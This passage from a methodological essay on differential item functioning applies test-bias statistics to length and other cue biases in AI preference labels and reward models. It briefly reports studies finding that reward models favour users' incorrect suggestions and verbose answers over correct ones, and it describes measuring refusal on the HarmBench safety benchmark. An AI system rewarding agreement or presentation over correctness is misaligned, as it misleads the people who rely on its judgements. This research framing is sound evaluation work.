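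Meredith and Millsap showed that when it fails, the two definitions will often disagree in practice. They concluded that methods based only on observed variables can't in general establish either that a measure is biased or that it is unbiased. In a companion paper, *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias* (1992), Millsap and Meredith extended the argument to tests that predict success at work or in education, and called the conditions for a valid inference restrictive.

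The argument is less damaging for an exam with 40 similar questions than the two-question example suggests, because a long exam comes closer to meeting the conditions. Preference data are far from meeting them, because most responses appear in only one comparison.

### Purification

A total score is also a poor criterion if many of the questions in it are biased. As *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees* explains, the sum of all the answers is sound only if no question has DIF or if the biases for and against each group cancel out. Purification tries to remove the biased questions from the criterion:

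1. Match people on the total score and test every question.
2. Remove the flagged questions from the matching score.
3. Test every question again with the new score. When testing a flagged question, add it back to the score for that test only.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until two successive rounds flag the same questions.

*Exploring differential item functioning in the SF-36* followed this procedure with a health questionnaire. A simpler two-step version stops after the first retest.

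Suppose that a test has ten questions. Question 1 is harder for the focal group by 1.2 in log-odds, question 2 is harder by 0.6, and the other eight are fair. Matching on a score subtracts, roughly, the average bias of the questions in that score from every result. If the analyst flags anything beyond 0.43, the lower ETS boundary, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | Questions in the score | Question 1 | Question 2 | Questions 3–10 | Flagged |
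|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–10 | −1.02 | −0.42 | +0.18 | 1 |
| 2 | 2–10 | −1.02 | −0.53 | +0.07 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 3–10 | −1.07 | −0.53 | 0 | 1 and 2 |

In the first round, question 1 distorts the score enough to hide the bias in question 2 and make the eight fair questions look slightly easier for the focal group. Removing question 1 reveals the bias in question 2, and removing both questions removes the apparent difference in the fair ones.

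An analyst who matches people on ability estimated from a fitted model can keep the flagged questions in the test. The lordif program, which Briggs describes, gives each flagged question separate parameters in the two groups, re-estimates everyone's ability and checks the questions again, repeating this until the set of flagged questions stops changing.

In *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures*, Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013) simulated 40 conditions and found that purification generally improved the results when all the biases ran in one direction, but generally made them worse when the biases balanced out. They still recommend purification when the pattern is unknown, because it does only slight harm when the biases balance out, while skipping it can do much more harm when they all run in one direction. Removing questions also makes the score less precise, which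 matters most for short questionnaires.

If all ten questions were harder for the focal group by 0.6, matching would subtract 0.6 from every result and no question would be flagged in any round. Briggs calls this the fundamental problem of DIF analysis, because no internal criterion can then separate bias from a real difference in ability. Anchors don't solve it. Bechger and Maris (2014) argue in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning* that the answers show only how difficult questions are relative to one another. A bias towards length that affects every preference label creates the same problem for any quality score derived from those labels.

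### One overall score or several narrower ones

A total score can also fail because the questions measure several abilities. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility in HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful content from language models. It tested whether the HarmBench score measures a single attribute, the tendency to refuse harmful requests.

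Stewart and colleagues used results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard where two AI judges had scored each response on a five-point scale. They counted a response as a pass only when both judges gave it full marks. Of the 398 prompts they analysed, 199 were direct requests, 99 placed the request in a longer context and 100 asked for copyrighted text.

The DIF analysis compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic, and 48 closed models with 33 that have open weights. It sorted the models into three bands of fitted ability and applied Mantel–Haenszel, then used logistic regression as a check. The cutoffs came from 5,000 simulated sets of results without DIF. Each cutoff was a value that the largest statistic in a set exceeded only 5% of the time.

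| Models matched on | Prompts tested | OpenAI and Anthropic, Mantel–Haenszel | OpenAI and Anthropic, logistic regression | Closed and open, either method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 398 | 13 | 17 | 0 |
| Score on direct requests | 199 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Score on requests in context | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score on copyright requests | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Closed models passed 77.6% of the prompts on average and open models passed 50.7%, yet no prompt showed DIF between them at this cutoff. OpenAI and Anthropic models had almost the same averages, 86.6% and 88.9%, but differed on 13 prompts after matching. Groups can therefore have very different averages without any flagged prompts, or similar averages despite differences in both directions on individual prompts.

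Most of the developer differences disappeared when the models were compared within one kind of prompt. To see how this can happen, suppose one developer's models pass 90% of direct requests and 50% of copyright requests, while another's pass 60% and 80%. With equal numbers of each kind, both average 70%. Matching on the average makes the direct requests appear to favour the first developer and the copyright requests the second. Matching on the copyright score instead compares models that refuse copyright requests equally well, so the apparent bias in those prompts disappears.

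Other evidence supports this explanation. A model with a separate ability for each kind of prompt predicted held-out results better than the best single-ability model, with a log-loss (a measure of prediction error) of 0.258 against 0.322. Abilities on direct requests and requests in context correlated at 0.785, but copyright ability correlated less with both, at 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing copyrighted text depends mostly on what a model has memorized. When they removed the copyright prompts, separating the other two kinds still improved predictions slightly.

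But narrower matching can also hide real differences, as Stewart and colleagues caution. If one developer had trained its models to be unusually strict about all copyright requests, those models would score higher on copyright overall as well as on each copyright prompt. Matching on the overall copyright score would then hide the difference, just as matching hides a bias that affects every question. The drop from 13 flags to 1 could have either explanation.

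The strict cutoff also makes the drop look more complete than it was. With a separate 5% cutoff for each prompt, about 20 of the 398 should be flagged by chance. Mantel–Haenszel flagged 94 when matching on the overall score and 50 when matching on the three narrower scores. Some of these flags may reflect the small groups and the training that models from one developer share.

The same choice arises with preference labels, because quality also has several parts. An analyst could match responses on overall quality or on separate scores for accuracy, clarity and completeness. If annotators weight completeness more heavily than the overall score does, longer responses may appear to have an unfair advantage that disappears after matching on the separate scores.

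### Candidates for preference data

Suppose that an analyst matches responses on some criterion s. It may miss a part of quality, u, and may itself favour the cue by an amount ρ per unit:

s = q − u + ρc.

Solving for q and substituting it into the comparison model gives

log-odds(i beats j) = (s_i − s_j) + (β − ρ)(c_i − c_j) + (u_i − u_j).

If the quality that the criterion misses rises by λ per unit of the cue among responses with the same s, the estimated cue coefficient will be roughly β − ρ + λ. A bias that the criterion shares with the labels cancels out, and the missed quality looks like an effect of the cue. Random errors in the criterion leave more quality differences unmatched.

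In the invented preference data, β is 0.44. Depending on the criterion, the analyst might get any of these estimates:

| Matching criterion | Bias in the criterion, ρ | Missing quality, λ | Estimated cue coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model that learned the labels perfectly | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward model that exaggerates the length bias | 0.80 | 0 | −0.36 |
| Reward model that penalizes length | −0.20 | 0 | 0.64 |
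| Experts who slightly favour long responses | 0.15 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Correctness only, when longer responses are also clearer | 0 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Ideal counterfactual pairs | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |

A reward model is the most convenient source of scores because it can rate any response. But a model trained on the labels under study tends to learn their biases, and matching on its scores then tends to hide them. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to repeated comparisons of the same responses have the same problem, even if the analyst leaves out the comparison being tested, because the other comparisons contain the same bias. A reward model trained on different labels helps only to the extent that those labels have different biases.

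Several biases appear to be common among reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including some of the best publicly available. On questions the models otherwise got right, they favored a user's incorrect suggestion 24–63% of the time. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when a correct answer began with an expression of doubt. Matching on reward model scores could therefore hide a bias in human labels toward agreement or confidence, or even make the labels appear biased in the opposite direction.

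Another option is to match on the strength of the language model that wrote each response. Ratings from sites such as Chatbot Arena are easy to get, but they come from users' preferences, and the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter questions whether those are a valid criterion for model quality. Like an overall win rate, such a rating includes any advantage a model gains from writing longer responses, so matching on it hides that part of the bias. Ratings from a benchmark with verified answers avoid this problem, but a model's skill at mathematics may be only weakly related to the quality of its poems or advice.

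A model's strength is also the same on every prompt, while its responses vary. An analyst can estimate the effect of length from cases where a model writes more or less than usual. But a response may be longer because it contains more useful information, which makes λ positive, or because the model can't answer the question and rambles, which makes λ negative.

Expert ratings are closer to the construct, particularly if the experts rate each response alone and did not supply the preference labels. The experts can still share the annotators' tastes. A rubric may reduce this bias by directing raters' attention to criteria such as accuracy or completeness, but any valuable quality missing from the rubric becomes part of λ. Having an AI judge apply the rubric makes ratings cheaper but does not remove the problem. Stewart and colleagues note that any biases in the two AI judges they used carry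 over to their HarmBench results.

### Holding correctness fixed

Verified correctness is the most objective of these criteria. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, and the length of the response does not affect the result.

Fein and colleagues used this approach to test reward models for length bias. They had a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, attempt grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark 100 times each. For each problem, they selected a correct and an incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words. The same language model then rewrote the correct solutions to be longer, averaging 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution is the original or the longer version.

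| Reward model | Prefers concise correct solution | Prefers verbose correct solution | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +1.66 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −0.83 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −1.21 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −0.37 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it appeared quite good at mathematics when the correct solutions were longer. The four newer models had the opposite bias and chose the incorrect solution more often when the correct one was verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length, which seems to have overcorrected it. Three of the five changes would count as large by the ETS standard for exam questions.

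However, correctness is only part of quality. The rewriting prompt asked for more explanation, context and detail on each step, as well as greater length. The result might be clearer to a pupil but tedious to someone who already knows the method. The changes in the table therefore combine the effect of length with any effect of the added content. They still show that presentation sometimes outweighs correctness in the newer reward models, which is hard to justify on a mathematics problem. The experiment measured reward models, not human annotators, but a developer could collect human labels for the same pairs.

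### Matching by construction

A counterfactual pair consists of two versions of one response that are meant to differ only in a chosen cue. If the edit leaves quality unchanged, q_i equals q_j and the comparison model reduces to

log-odds(i beats j) = β(c_i − c_j).

The analyst can then estimate β directly from the win rate, without a quality score.

This method depends on an edit that changes the cue without changing the quality of the response. Adding a list or a compliment may leave the substance intact, but it is difficult to triple the length of a solution without explaining more, repeating things or introducing errors. The estimated effect of the cue then includes the effect of any change in quality. The analyst also needs new labels, because ordinary preference datasets rarely contain two versions of the same response.

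Even perfect counterfactual pairs measure a cue's effect only when two responses are equally good. Annotators might choose the longer version when the two are equally good, but ignore length when one response is clearly better. The estimate would then be correct for ties in quality but too high for most real comparisons. Comparing both versions with the same third response, as Fein and colleagues did with their incorrect solutions, lets the analyst measure the cue's effect when quality also differs. Repeating this with third responses that range from much worse to much better would show whether the effect is uniform.

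## What comparisons alone cannot reveal

Some quantities stay unknown however many answers an analyst collects, because two different explanations predict exactly the same answers. One example is a bias that affects every question on a test. The effect of a cue on preference labels can be another.

### Ability and difficulty

In the Rasch model, the problem follows in four steps:

1. A person's chance of a right answer depends only on θ − b, so adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty changes nothing.
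2. Each person belongs to only one group, so the analyst can add one number in the reference group and another in the focal group.
3. The answers therefore determine how difficult the questions are relative to one another within each group, but not how the two groups' scales line up.
4. If every question is harder for the focal group by the same amount, the answers look just as they would if the questions were fair and the group's average ability were lower by that amount.

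The problem grows if questions can also differ between the groups in discrimination. The analyst can then stretch one group's scale as well as shift it, and needs assumptions to fix both (Wallin and Huang, 2026, *Differential Item Functioning: Methodological Advances in Detection, Identification, and Interpretation*).

### Two anchors and two pass rates

An anchor fixes the scales by assumption. Timo Bechger, Gunter Maris and Huub Verstralen of the Dutch testing institute Cito use an example in *A different view on DIF* to show how much can depend on that assumption. Pupils in the last year of primary school and the first year of secondary school answer the same three questions: the subtraction 365 − 277; the expression (4 + 2 × 3) − 7, which requires knowing the order of operations; and a sum of fractions. The Rasch model fits each group, but relative to the other two questions, the subtraction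 is 1.5 units harder on the model's scale for the secondary pupils.

With the subtraction's difficulty for primary pupils set to zero, the two possible anchors give these results:

| | Primary pupils | Secondary pupils, other two questions as anchor | Secondary pupils, subtraction as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the subtraction | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Difficulty of the order of operations | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
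| Difficulty of the fractions | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Secondary pupils above the pass mark | | half | about 10% |

A secondary pupil with an ability of 1.5 in the first analysis has an ability of zero in the second. Both analyses give this pupil a 50% chance on the subtraction, 73% on the order of operations and 62% on the fractions. The same holds for every other pupil, so the two analyses fit the answers equally well. (The second has one more free parameter if the analyst lets the gap between the other two questions change, but the resulting advantage in fit disappears as the sample grows.)

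There are reasonable arguments for both anchors. The questions on the order of operations and fractions form the largest set that kept its relative difficulty, which supports using them if biased questions are a minority, as analysts often assume. Curriculum experts could argue for the subtraction question because it is the only one that both groups should find easy. Primary pupils may not have learned the order of operations, and secondary pupils have had more practice with fractions. A school system would draw very different conclusions from a pass rate of one half than from one of one tenth, and the pupils' answers give no reason to prefer either rate.

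### Testing pairs of questions

Bechger and his co-authors responded by changing what the analyst tests. They defined DIF as a property of pairs of questions, because the difference between two difficulties doesn't depend on the choice of zero. For questions i and j, the statistic is

D_ij = [(b_i − b_j) in the reference group − (b_i − b_j) in the focal group] / SE,

where SE is the standard error of the top line. A value beyond about ±2 means that the two questions have moved relative to each other. An overall test compares every question with one reference question and combines the results into a chi-square, which comes out the same whichever reference question the analyst picks.

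With 200 simulated pupils in each group, the three-question example gave an overall chi-square of 20.5, far above the 5% critical value of 5.99. The difficulty of the subtraction question relative to the order-of-operations question (4.46) and the fractions question (2.86) differed significantly between the groups, but the relative difficulty of those other two questions did not (1.62). These results show which relative difficulties changed, but they don't identify the question at fault.

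They also applied the test to real data from an intelligence test. Of the 12-year-olds in the sample, 424 took a 15-question section on a computer and 572 took it on paper. The questions looked the same in both formats, but their relative difficulties differed (p < 0.0001), and the difference was significant at the 5% level for about 22% of the pairs of questions. The questions seemed to fall into three clusters, of seven, five and three questions, within which relative difficulties were roughly the same in both formats. Any of these clusters could serve as an anchor, but each would give a different comparison between the two groups.

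A standard likelihood-ratio test with purification did not reveal this structure. It produced a single list of "DIF items", many of which had not moved relative to one another. Bechger and his co-authors interpret the clusters as measures of slightly different abilities and suggest reporting the group difference separately for each cluster. Separate reporting is more informative than a list of flagged questions, but it doesn't help a developer decide which questions to remove.

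In *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling*, Halpin (2025) calls the lack of a test for individual questions a practical shortcoming of the pair method. Finding that no pair has moved also doesn't show that the questions are fair, since they could all have the same bias.

### The charge of circularity

In a 1993 chapter, Gregory Camilli argued against methods that look for item bias using only internal criteria. He called DIF circular, a difficulty William Angoff had raised in 1982. Halpin describes the circularity in terms of scales. Comparing a question's difficulty in two groups requires a common scale, building that scale requires questions that are equally difficult in both groups, and finding those questions requires comparing their difficulties.

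The objection is correct about a test's average bias. Janice Scheuneman wrote in 1981 that the average bias becomes part of the apparent difference between the groups, and only the variation around that average can still be found. An internal analysis can therefore still find the one question in 40 that depends on knowledge of baseball.

Humphry and Montuoro (2021), in *The Rasch Model Cannot Reveal Systematic Differential Item Functioning in Single Tests*, trace the problem to how the model estimates ability. The estimate for a person with 12 right answers is the ability at which the predicted chances of success on all the questions add up to 12. The predicted and actual totals are therefore equal for both girls and boys who scored 12. A bias against girls on every question lowers both their scores and their estimated abilities, so there is no discrepancy to detect.

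Humphry and Montuoro suspect that this explains some reassuring results. In 1987, Fritz Drasgow found no overall bias in the English and mathematics tests of the ACT, an American college entrance exam. He reported that several readers of a draft had suggested his method would make the groups' curves match even if real differences existed. His model had three parameters per question, so the argument about Rasch totals doesn't apply exactly, but Humphry and Montuoro think the same mechanism may have been at work.

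Their alternative is to estimate ability from the whole test and then check whether each group does as well as predicted on subsets of the questions. For example, girls might do worse than predicted on questions with difficult vocabulary and better on questions with only numbers. This can reveal a bias that affects many questions, but the comparison is still relative. The discrepancies over the whole test add up to zero, so if girls do worse than predicted on some questions, they must do better than predicted on others. Humphry and Montuoro also suggest giving the same people additional questions on the same construct. This avoids the circularity only if there is some reason, from outside the answers, to think that the new questions are fair.

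Researchers who evaluate language models face the same circularity. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) used Lord's test to choose anchors for comparing models' safety across languages. To reduce this concern, it checked the anchors with two methods that match on total score. Their DIF rankings correlated modestly with those from Lord's test (0.36 for logistic regression and 0.24 for Mantel–Haenszel). In the logistic regression, the anchors also had a much lower median chi-square than the other candidates (20.0 against 51.8). These checks make it more likely that the anchors differ less across languages than the other prompts do. They can't rule out a bias that all the prompts share in some language, because the total scores would contain it too.

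### When every response has its own quality

The model for preference data has the same gap. Suppose that each response's quality can take any value. Choose any number δ, replace β by β + δ, and replace each response's quality q_i by q_i − δc_i. The log-odds that response i beats response j are then

(q_i − δc_i) − (q_j − δc_j) + (β + δ)(c_i − c_j) = q_i − q_j + β(c_i − c_j),

exactly as before. No number of labels can therefore determine β. With enough comparisons of the same responses, the analyst can estimate each response's total score, q + βc, but not how much of it is quality.

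Suppose that many annotators compare four responses with each other, and that the cue is length in hundreds of words. The total scores, measured from response A, fit any of these explanations:

| Response | Length in words | Total score | Quality if β = 0 | Quality if β = 0.5 | Quality if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 200 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| C | 300 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
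| D | 400 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

In all three cases D beats A 82% of the time. If annotators ignore length, D is much better than A. If they add a full point for every hundred words, D is the worst of the four and A is the best. A reward model that reproduced the labels perfectly would learn the total scores, so its accuracy couldn't show which case is true either.

This is a more serious problem than the arbitrary zero of the Bradley–Terry scale, because the choice of β changes which response counts as best. The choice of zero is harmless, since moving every score by the same amount changes no difference between responses. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends making the scores sum to zero because this minimizes the total variance of the estimates.

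Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, distinguish static covariates, which are the same in every comparison, from dynamic ones, which vary between comparisons. A response's score can absorb anything static, including its length. A response's position is dynamic because it can appear first in one comparison and second in another. An analyst can therefore use repeated comparisons of the same responses to estimate how much annotators favour the first response, but not how much they favour the longer one. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) gives the general condition. In plain terms, the analyst can't estimate a cue's coefficient if a separate score for each response could reproduce every difference in the cue.

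Ordinary preference datasets contain even less information, since most responses appear in only one comparison. Each pair then has its own gap in quality, and a single label can't determine even the total scores. The best-fitting difference between the two scores is infinite, because the fit keeps improving as the winner's lead grows.

Comparing two sources of labels that agree on quality can reveal the difference between their cue coefficients, but not the bias they share. This is because adding δ to both coefficients and adjusting the qualities to compensate changes neither the probabilities nor the difference between the coefficients.

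### What can determine the cue coefficient

The analyst needs something that rules out every value of δ except zero, and an outside measure of quality does this directly. If experts judge A and D equally good, the whole gap of 1.5 between their total scores must come from the extra 300 words, so β is 0.5. If the experts' ratings aren't in log-odds, the analyst also has to estimate how much one rating point is worth in log-odds, which takes at least three responses. Any bias in the ratings also biases the estimate of β.

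Another solution is to describe quality with fewer parameters. An analyst might give each chatbot a single quality parameter, assuming that all of its responses are equally good and differ only in length. Suppose that two chatbots win equally often when their responses are the same length, and one wins 60% of the time when its response is 100 words longer. Then β is 0.41. The trick with δ no longer works, because one number per chatbot can't change with the length of each response. Regressions that adjust chatbot leaderboards for length use this approach. As with matching on a model's strength, they would count any extra quality in a chatbot's longer responses as an effect of length.

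A counterfactual pair works like an anchor. Suppose someone pads response A to 200 words without changing its quality, and the padded version beats the original 62% of the time. Then β is again 0.5, and response C is the best of the four by 0.6. If β is the same for all responses, one such pair, with enough labels, determines the quality of all the others. But a flawed edit, like a biased anchor, affects every result. If the padding also made the response clearer, and this added 0.2 to its quality, the correct β would be 0.3, and response D would be better than A by 0.6 rather than equal to it.

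Without outside information or new labels, the analyst can still assume that the cue is neutral, meaning that responses with more of it are on average neither better nor worse. Fan, Hou and Yu (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates*, make their model estimable with a condition of this kind, requiring the part of each item's score that the covariates don't explain to be uncorrelated with those covariates. For the four responses this gives a β of 0.56, the slope of an ordinary regression of total score on length. The condition is convenient for summarizing a ranking, but using it to measure bias is circular, because it attributes to the cue all the quality that rises or falls with it.

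Each additional cue also needs its own assumption. A model with length, lists and flattery has three separate numbers like δ. Knowing that lists are neutral determines only the number for lists, so the effects of length and flattery remain unknown.

### Methods that need no chosen anchor

Several methods promise to find biased questions without a chosen anchor. They all replace it with an assumption about the overall pattern of bias.

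In *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) choose the scale that minimizes the sum of the absolute biases. The analyst fits the model with any question as a temporary anchor, then shifts the scale to minimize that sum. The choice of temporary anchor doesn't affect the result. If all the questions discriminate equally, the shift subtracts the median bias from every question's bias. The method also gives valid p-values for each question, which purification doesn't guarantee.

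If all the questions are equally discriminating, the method is guaranteed to find the right scale when more than half of them are fair. If the most discriminating question is twice as discriminating as the least, the guarantee requires more than two thirds to be fair. Both requirements are looser if the biases run in both directions.

Halpin's robust scaling treats biased questions as outliers. The analyst fits the item response model separately in each group and, in the simplest case, takes the difference between each question's two difficulties. Without DIF, every difference estimates the same quantity, the gap between the two groups' scales. The method averages these estimates, giving less weight to those far from the average and none to those beyond a cutoff. It repeats the calculation until the average settles, then flags the questions left with no weight as having DIF. The analyst sets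 the cutoff to give a chosen rate of false alarms in large samples.

Halpin developed the method for tests translated for other cultures, where analysts can't name fair questions in advance or assume that biased ones are rare. Its main guarantee applies when fewer than half of the questions have DIF. *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome Measure Used* (Halpin and Gilbert, 2024) gives a weaker condition for large samples. The fair questions must outnumber any group of questions that share exactly the same bias.

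The assumptions lead to different results when many questions are biased. The first row below is an example from Wallin and Huang. The table shows what three methods that need no anchor would report for a fair question, given unlimited data and equal discriminations:

| True biases | Average bias set to zero | Smallest sum of absolute biases | Robust scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.8 | −0.28 | 0 | 0 |
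| 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | −0.37 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | −0.36 | −0.60 | −0.60 |

Robust scaling does best in the second row because the three fair questions agree exactly and the four biased ones don't. With a few hundred people in each group, the four biased questions could look like a single cluster and pull the estimate toward them. In the third row, the biased questions form the majority and the fair ones appear biased.

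Bechger and Maris object to the assumption that biased questions are a minority, calling it an opinion that no data can prove or disprove. They add, crediting their colleague Norman Verhelst, that questions flagged in a test where they are a minority may pass in another test where they are the majority. This can matter in practice. In the data from the computer and paper tests, even the largest cluster contained only seven of the 15 questions. The assumption is more reasonable for a professionally made exam, where writers and reviewers have already tried to remove biased questions. Preference pairs rarely go through a comparable review.

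Robust scaling could still help with some preference data. If experts and crowd workers compared the same 20 chatbots, and most of the chatbots appealed equally to both groups, it could flag a few that appealed unusually strongly to one group. It is less suited to a bias that affects every comparison. Halpin and Gilbert use it to check whether the measured benefit of a teaching programme depends on the particular questions in the test, and they count an effect as impact if it would carry over to other questions on the same construct. A preference for long responses would carry over to new prompts in the same way, so it would be counted as a real difference in quality in this kind of analysis.

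Applying the same idea to the cue coefficient doesn't work either. If each response has its own quality, the explanation with the least bias is always β = 0, whatever the labels are. *Covariate Assisted Entity Ranking with Sparse Intrinsic Scores* (Fan, Hou and Yu, 2024) makes the opposite assumption, that covariates fully explain the scores of all but a few items. With one cue and four responses, its condition allows one exception. Responses A, B and D lie on a straight line, so β would be 0.5 and C would be the exception. This may be a sensible way to predict future comparisons, but it would measure bias correctly only if most responses were equally good after accounting for length.

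## Statistical causes of false alarms and missed cues

An outside measure of quality makes it possible to estimate the cue coefficient β. Random errors in that measure are enough to make the estimate wrong, even if the measure is unbiased.

### Errors in the matching score

Suppose experts rate each response separately, and long responses are better than short ones by 0.5 standard deviations on average. The ratings are not biased by length, but their reliability is 0.7, so 30% of the variation in ratings within each length group is noise. The best estimate of a response's quality is then 0.7 times its rating plus 0.3 times its group's average. A long and a short response with the same rating therefore differ in expected quality by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 standard deviations. If each standard deviation of quality adds 1.3 to the log-odds of winning, this difference adds about 0.2, an odds ratio of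 1.2. Annotators who ignore length will seem to choose the longer of two equally good responses 55% of the time.

If the long responses were worse on average, the error would have the opposite sign and could hide an equally large real preference for length.

Collecting more labels only makes the error look more convincing. The standard error of β is roughly 2/√n for n pairs, so the false effect would be one standard error from zero with 100 pairs, three with 1,000 and about 31 with 100,000. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with 120 simulated summer days on which heat increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths were correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot the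 day felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions, the analysis with heat ratings found a separate link between sales and deaths 92% of the time.

They also calculated how often such false findings occur in studies of different sizes. The correlations below are those of the confounding variable with the predictor and with the outcome:

| Sample size | Correlations | False findings, reliability 0.4 | False findings, reliability 0.8 |
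|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

False findings are usually most common when reliability is between 0.3 and 0.7. If it is much lower, every observed correlation becomes too weak to detect. The reliability of a single expert's rating of a response could easily fall within that range.

### Correcting for unreliability

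SIBTEST's regression correction deals with this kind of error. Shealy and Stout (1991), in *A Procedure to Detect Item Bias Present Simultaneously in Several Items*, start from the gap between two groups with the same matching score and split it into two parts:

P_r − P_f ≈ [T_r(θ_r) − T_f(θ_r)] + [T_f(θ_r) − T_f(θ_f)].

T_r and T_f are the reference and focal groups' chances of success at a given ability, and θ_r and θ_f are the average abilities of the members of each group who have this score. The bracket that contains only θ_r compares people of equal ability, so it measures bias. The other bracket is leftover impact, which the analyst removes by adjusting both groups' results to the midpoint between their estimated true scores.

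A similar correction for preference data would replace each rating with the group average plus 0.7 times the rating's distance from that average. For a continuous cue such as length, the average rating at each length could replace the group average. In the example, this correction brings the estimate of β back to zero. However, the analyst needs to know the reliability of the ratings. Assuming 0.8 instead of 0.7 would remove only a little over half of the false effect. The correlation between two experts' ratings can provide an estimate, but it counts any taste the experts share as reliable variation, so the correction removes the effect of noise but not of shared bias.

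DeMars found that the correction effectively reduced false alarms for Mantel–Haenszel and for the logistic regression test for uniform DIF, but not for the logistic regression test for non-uniform DIF.

Researchers disagree about how much measurement error raises false-alarm rates in ordinary exams. Shealy and Stout simulated tests of 25 and 40 questions with 1,000 to 3,000 people per group. Without bias, both SIBTEST and uncorrected Mantel–Haenszel had false-alarm rates reasonably close to the intended 5%, even when the groups' abilities differed by one standard deviation. Riley also found Mantel–Haenszel robust to large ability differences in data that fit the Rasch model. By contrast, JoonHo Lee's *Reliability-Targeted Simulation of Item Response Data* (2026) reports false-alarm rates of 10–15% with a difference of only half a standard deviation.

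Differences between the simulations probably explain much of the disagreement. Lee's questions varied in discrimination, and Magis and De Boeck (2014), in *Type I Error Inflation in DIF Identification With Mantel-Haenszel*, identify varying discrimination combined with impact as a cause of false alarms. Lee also grouped scores into bands about three points wide and left the studied question out of the matching score, an omission that Tan and colleagues had found to favour the abler group. Preference data are probably closer to Lee's conditions than to Riley's, since quality ratings need not fit a Rasch model.

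*Item Discrimination and Type I Error in the Detection of Differential Item Functioning* proposes using simulated false-alarm rates to guide adjustments to the significance level when groups differ in ability. This helps little with 100,000 preference pairs, where a false effect 31 standard errors from zero would be significant at any reasonable level.

### Random answers

Groups that differ in ability can also produce false DIF when the model's curve has the wrong shape. *Type I Error Inflation for Detecting DIF in the Presence of Impact* (DeMars, 2010) explains that this can happen when a model does not account for guessing. Weak examinees still get some multiple-choice questions right by chance, but an ordinary logistic curve falls towards zero. If one group contains more weak examinees, the misfit affects that group more and can look like DIF.

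Annotators who sometimes click at random would cause a similar problem. If 20% of labels are random and the rest depend only on quality, the better response wins 68% of the time when it leads by 1 in log-odds and 86% of the time when it leads by 3. These win rates correspond to log-odds of 0.78 and 1.83. If the longer response is always the better one in the data, the model with a cue coefficient fits both values exactly with a slope of 0.53 for quality and a β of 0.25, even though length has no effect. If the shorter response were better just as often and by the same amounts, the errors would balance and β would be zero.

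An analyst can add a share of random labels to the model, or compare responses within bands of quality difference so that the result doesn't depend on a particular curve.

### Very large samples and many cues

If the longer response wins 50.5% of 100,000 pairs, it is 3.2 standard errors above 50%, which is significant even at the 1% level. Yet the shift in log-odds is only 0.02, compared with the 0.43 that ETS requires for slight to moderate DIF. With 100 pairs, by contrast, a β of 0.3 is only about 1.5 standard errors from zero and will usually go undetected.

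Hagquist and Andrich (2017), in *Recent advances in analysis of differential item functioning in health research*, analysed answers from 11,068 Swedish students but adjusted their tests to a sample size of 960 to keep trivial differences from being significant. This works, but 960 is arbitrary, and the adjustment makes the results look less precise than they are. A confidence interval is more informative. In the example it runs from 50.2% to 50.8%, so the analyst can be confident that the effect exists and is tiny. Whether it is small enough to ignore depends on how developers will use the labels, so they should choose the smallest effect that matters before seeing the results.

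Software can measure hundreds of features of a response, and testing 500 harmless cues at the 5% level will flag about 25 of them by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Hagquist and Andrich ran three tests on each of eight questions, so they used 0.05/24, or about 0.002. For 500 cues the level would be 0.0001, which requires a result 3.9 standard errors from zero. With 100,000 pairs, a win rate of 50.7% would still be enough, so the correction is mainly a problem in small datasets, where it can hide important cues. An alternative is to use half of the labels to pick out promising cues and the other half to test only those cues.

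None of these adjustments removes the errors caused by unreliable ratings or random clicks, and those errors will appear again in the second half of the data.

### Artificial DIF and failed purification

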